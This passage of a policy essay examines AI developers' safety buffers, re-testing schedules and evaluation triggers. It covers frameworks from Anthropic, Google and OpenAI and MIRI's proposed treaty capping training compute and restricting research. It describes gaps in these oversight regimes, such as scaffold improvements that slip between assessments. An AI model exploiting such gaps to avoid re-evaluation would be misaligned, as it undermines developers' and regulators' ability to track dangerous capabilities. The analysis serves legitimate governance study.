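Davidson and colleagues proposed a *safety buffer* in 2023 because of this uncertainty. A developer would take protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one, so that later enhancements could not make the model dangerous before anyone reacted. Davidson and colleagues could not derive the right size for the buffer because they did not know how much combined enhancements would improve a model.

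SaferAI's rate of a tenfold gain per year is equivalent to about 3.2-fold over six months, and the range of fourfold to fortyfold per year is equivalent to 2-fold to 6.3-fold. If the rate were right and applied to a single model, a developer that re-tested its models every six months would need a buffer of about that size between tests.

Anthropic's early rules included a sixfold buffer, a requirement to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and a comprehensive assessment every three months, according to its policy's changelog. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first two with broader requirements, such as matching the effort expected of an adversary and informally estimating how further research would affect results. It said the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also changed the assessment schedule to every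 fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or every six months of accumulated enhancements, because the three-month schedule had left its teams too little time for thorough tests.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, no longer has the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it offers to the public at that date, so older models get regular reviews even if nobody has retrained them. But the policy does not specify whether Anthropic must repeat old tests with newer scaffolds. It requires extra analyses between reports only when the company has a more capable model, not when there is a better way to use an existing one.

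Even a well-chosen buffer does little if reaching it doesn't oblige the developer to act, and Anthropic's commitments to act have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. It now commits to delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they all have strong protections, though it says it would also consider pausing in other cases.

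Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a "safety buffer" but doesn't put a number on it. An "alert threshold" is meant to warn that a model could reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress seems too fast for the current buffer, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. It tries to test models with the scaffolding and inference compute that people will probably use, which should catch much of the elicitation gap at release. But it checks later versions of a model for new capabilities when a post-training run ends, so a better scaffold from an outside team doesn't trigger that check, although Google says it also learns from monitoring after release.

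OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, comes closest to acknowledging that models improve after release. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. The framework promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. This is a sensible margin when tests are imprecise, but it covers only uncertainty about what the model can do now. A model that is clearly below the threshold today gets no added margin for gains from later methods.

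OpenAI wrote this framework partly to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, which could include a much better scaffold. An outline framework by METR (2025), which links to the code's safety chapter, has separate headings for monitoring after release and for updates to the report on each model.

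Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues criticise the three companies' frameworks for re-assessing models mainly after training events, such as a finished post-training run or a jump in effective compute. Someone could rewrite a scaffold between two assessments without triggering a new one. The researchers want auditors to track changes to the scaffold too, especially when an agent rewrites its own tools. Their criticism fits Google's rule for later versions well but is less fair to Anthropic, which now reports at regular intervals. Tracking would work best for a company's own scaffolds, because the company can't see those that outsiders build, least of all around a model whose weights are public.

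Past gains give some reason to doubt small margins. Epoch AI's central estimate was that training a model to reason improved it as much as using about 10 times the pretraining compute, which is more than Anthropic's old buffer of 6 times. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning had made it possible to unlock new capabilities with less training than before. The company was therefore releasing models more often and needed automated tests to keep up, along with occasional deeper checks.

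### Halts that also restrict research

Re-testing works well when companies replace their models every few months, but a halt lasting years or decades needs either rules on the methods that improve models after release or a cap low enough to leave room for the gains from those methods.

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is below the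 training compute of some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴). The agreement would let people keep using existing models.

The agreement would also restrict research on better training algorithms and on anything else that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would not last without such a ban. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They worry more about sudden advances, which give less warning. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed about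 sevenfold, and a future method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could put the agreement at risk.

The s1 project, from earlier in 2025, shows why the compute limits would not be enough on their own. It doubled a Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition by fine-tuning it for the equivalent of seven hours on one H100 chip. That took at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the fine-tuning counts as a separate run, this is at most about a four-hundredth of the level at which monitoring would begin. The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, but s1 used exactly 16. Inspectors would check that the larger permitted runs used only approved methods, but they would not check a run like this one.

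The ban on research would therefore have to stop people from inventing or sharing such methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That seems more plausible for new training algorithms than for scaffolds, because ordinary software engineers can write a scaffold and coding agents can now search for better ones overnight. The draft also makes exceptions for safe, specialised applications. A better memory for a coding agent could pass as an ordinary product improvement and still make the model more capable at almost everything.

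An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and centres on a worldwide limit on compute. One practical advantage of such a limit is that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than a new idea. On its own, the limit would not prevent gains from better prompts, scaffolds, cheap fine-tuning or larger inference budgets. Whoever set it would have to estimate all of those gains in advance and subtract them from the permitted level.

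MIRI's plan avoids part of this problem by starting the halt early. Scher and colleagues want it to begin before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running or could automate much of AI research. After that point, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. On this argument, a rule that covers only training would come too late if it capped models close to human level.

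### Whether a cap near human level would hold

Few of these authors directly discuss a cap near human level, but their arguments bear on it. The argument that later gains would be small and foreseeable starts from diminishing returns, which Lifland and colleagues expect for any single model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that frozen weights impose an eventual ceiling. They also advise programmers to move to a better model before adding more agents, because the choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied. Apart from the model, however, they varied only the feedback between rounds, so their result is little evidence about what a much better scaffold could do. The narrowing gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench also suggests that later gains would be small, although scores near the maximum could explain it.

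Google gives a reason to think a developer could foresee such gains in at least one field, machine-learning research. It accepts that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's ability to do harm, and says its tests must be conservative for that reason. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google does into using AI for machine-learning research, so its own progress there is a guide to what its models can do. This is reasonable for existing methods, but it doesn't help with methods nobody has found yet, and a cap would give many more people a reason to look for them.

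Davidson and colleagues argue that many people could produce large gains. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% of the original training, or under $5,000 for a model of that size, so many more people could extend its abilities, and in ways its developer did not anticipate. Scher and colleagues add that a major advance might come with almost no warning.

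Both sides could be right, because the total gain could have a ceiling and still come in large jumps. A cap near human level leaves little room between the permitted level and the dangerous one, so the size of the next jump matters more than the average rate of improvement. The clearest jumps so far came when developers turned models that gave single answers into agents, and when they trained models to reason. Current models have both from the start, so they can't make either jump after release. Nobody has shown whether a third jump is coming.

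The margin also has to be larger for models whose weights are published, because nobody can withdraw them. The margin for a model on its developer's own servers only has to last until the next test, but for published weights it would have to cover every enhancement found while the cap lasts. Even gains of threefold a year, less than the lowest SaferAI figure, would compound to a factor of 243 after five years. Gains for a single model would probably slow down well before then, but no current framework includes an estimate of when.
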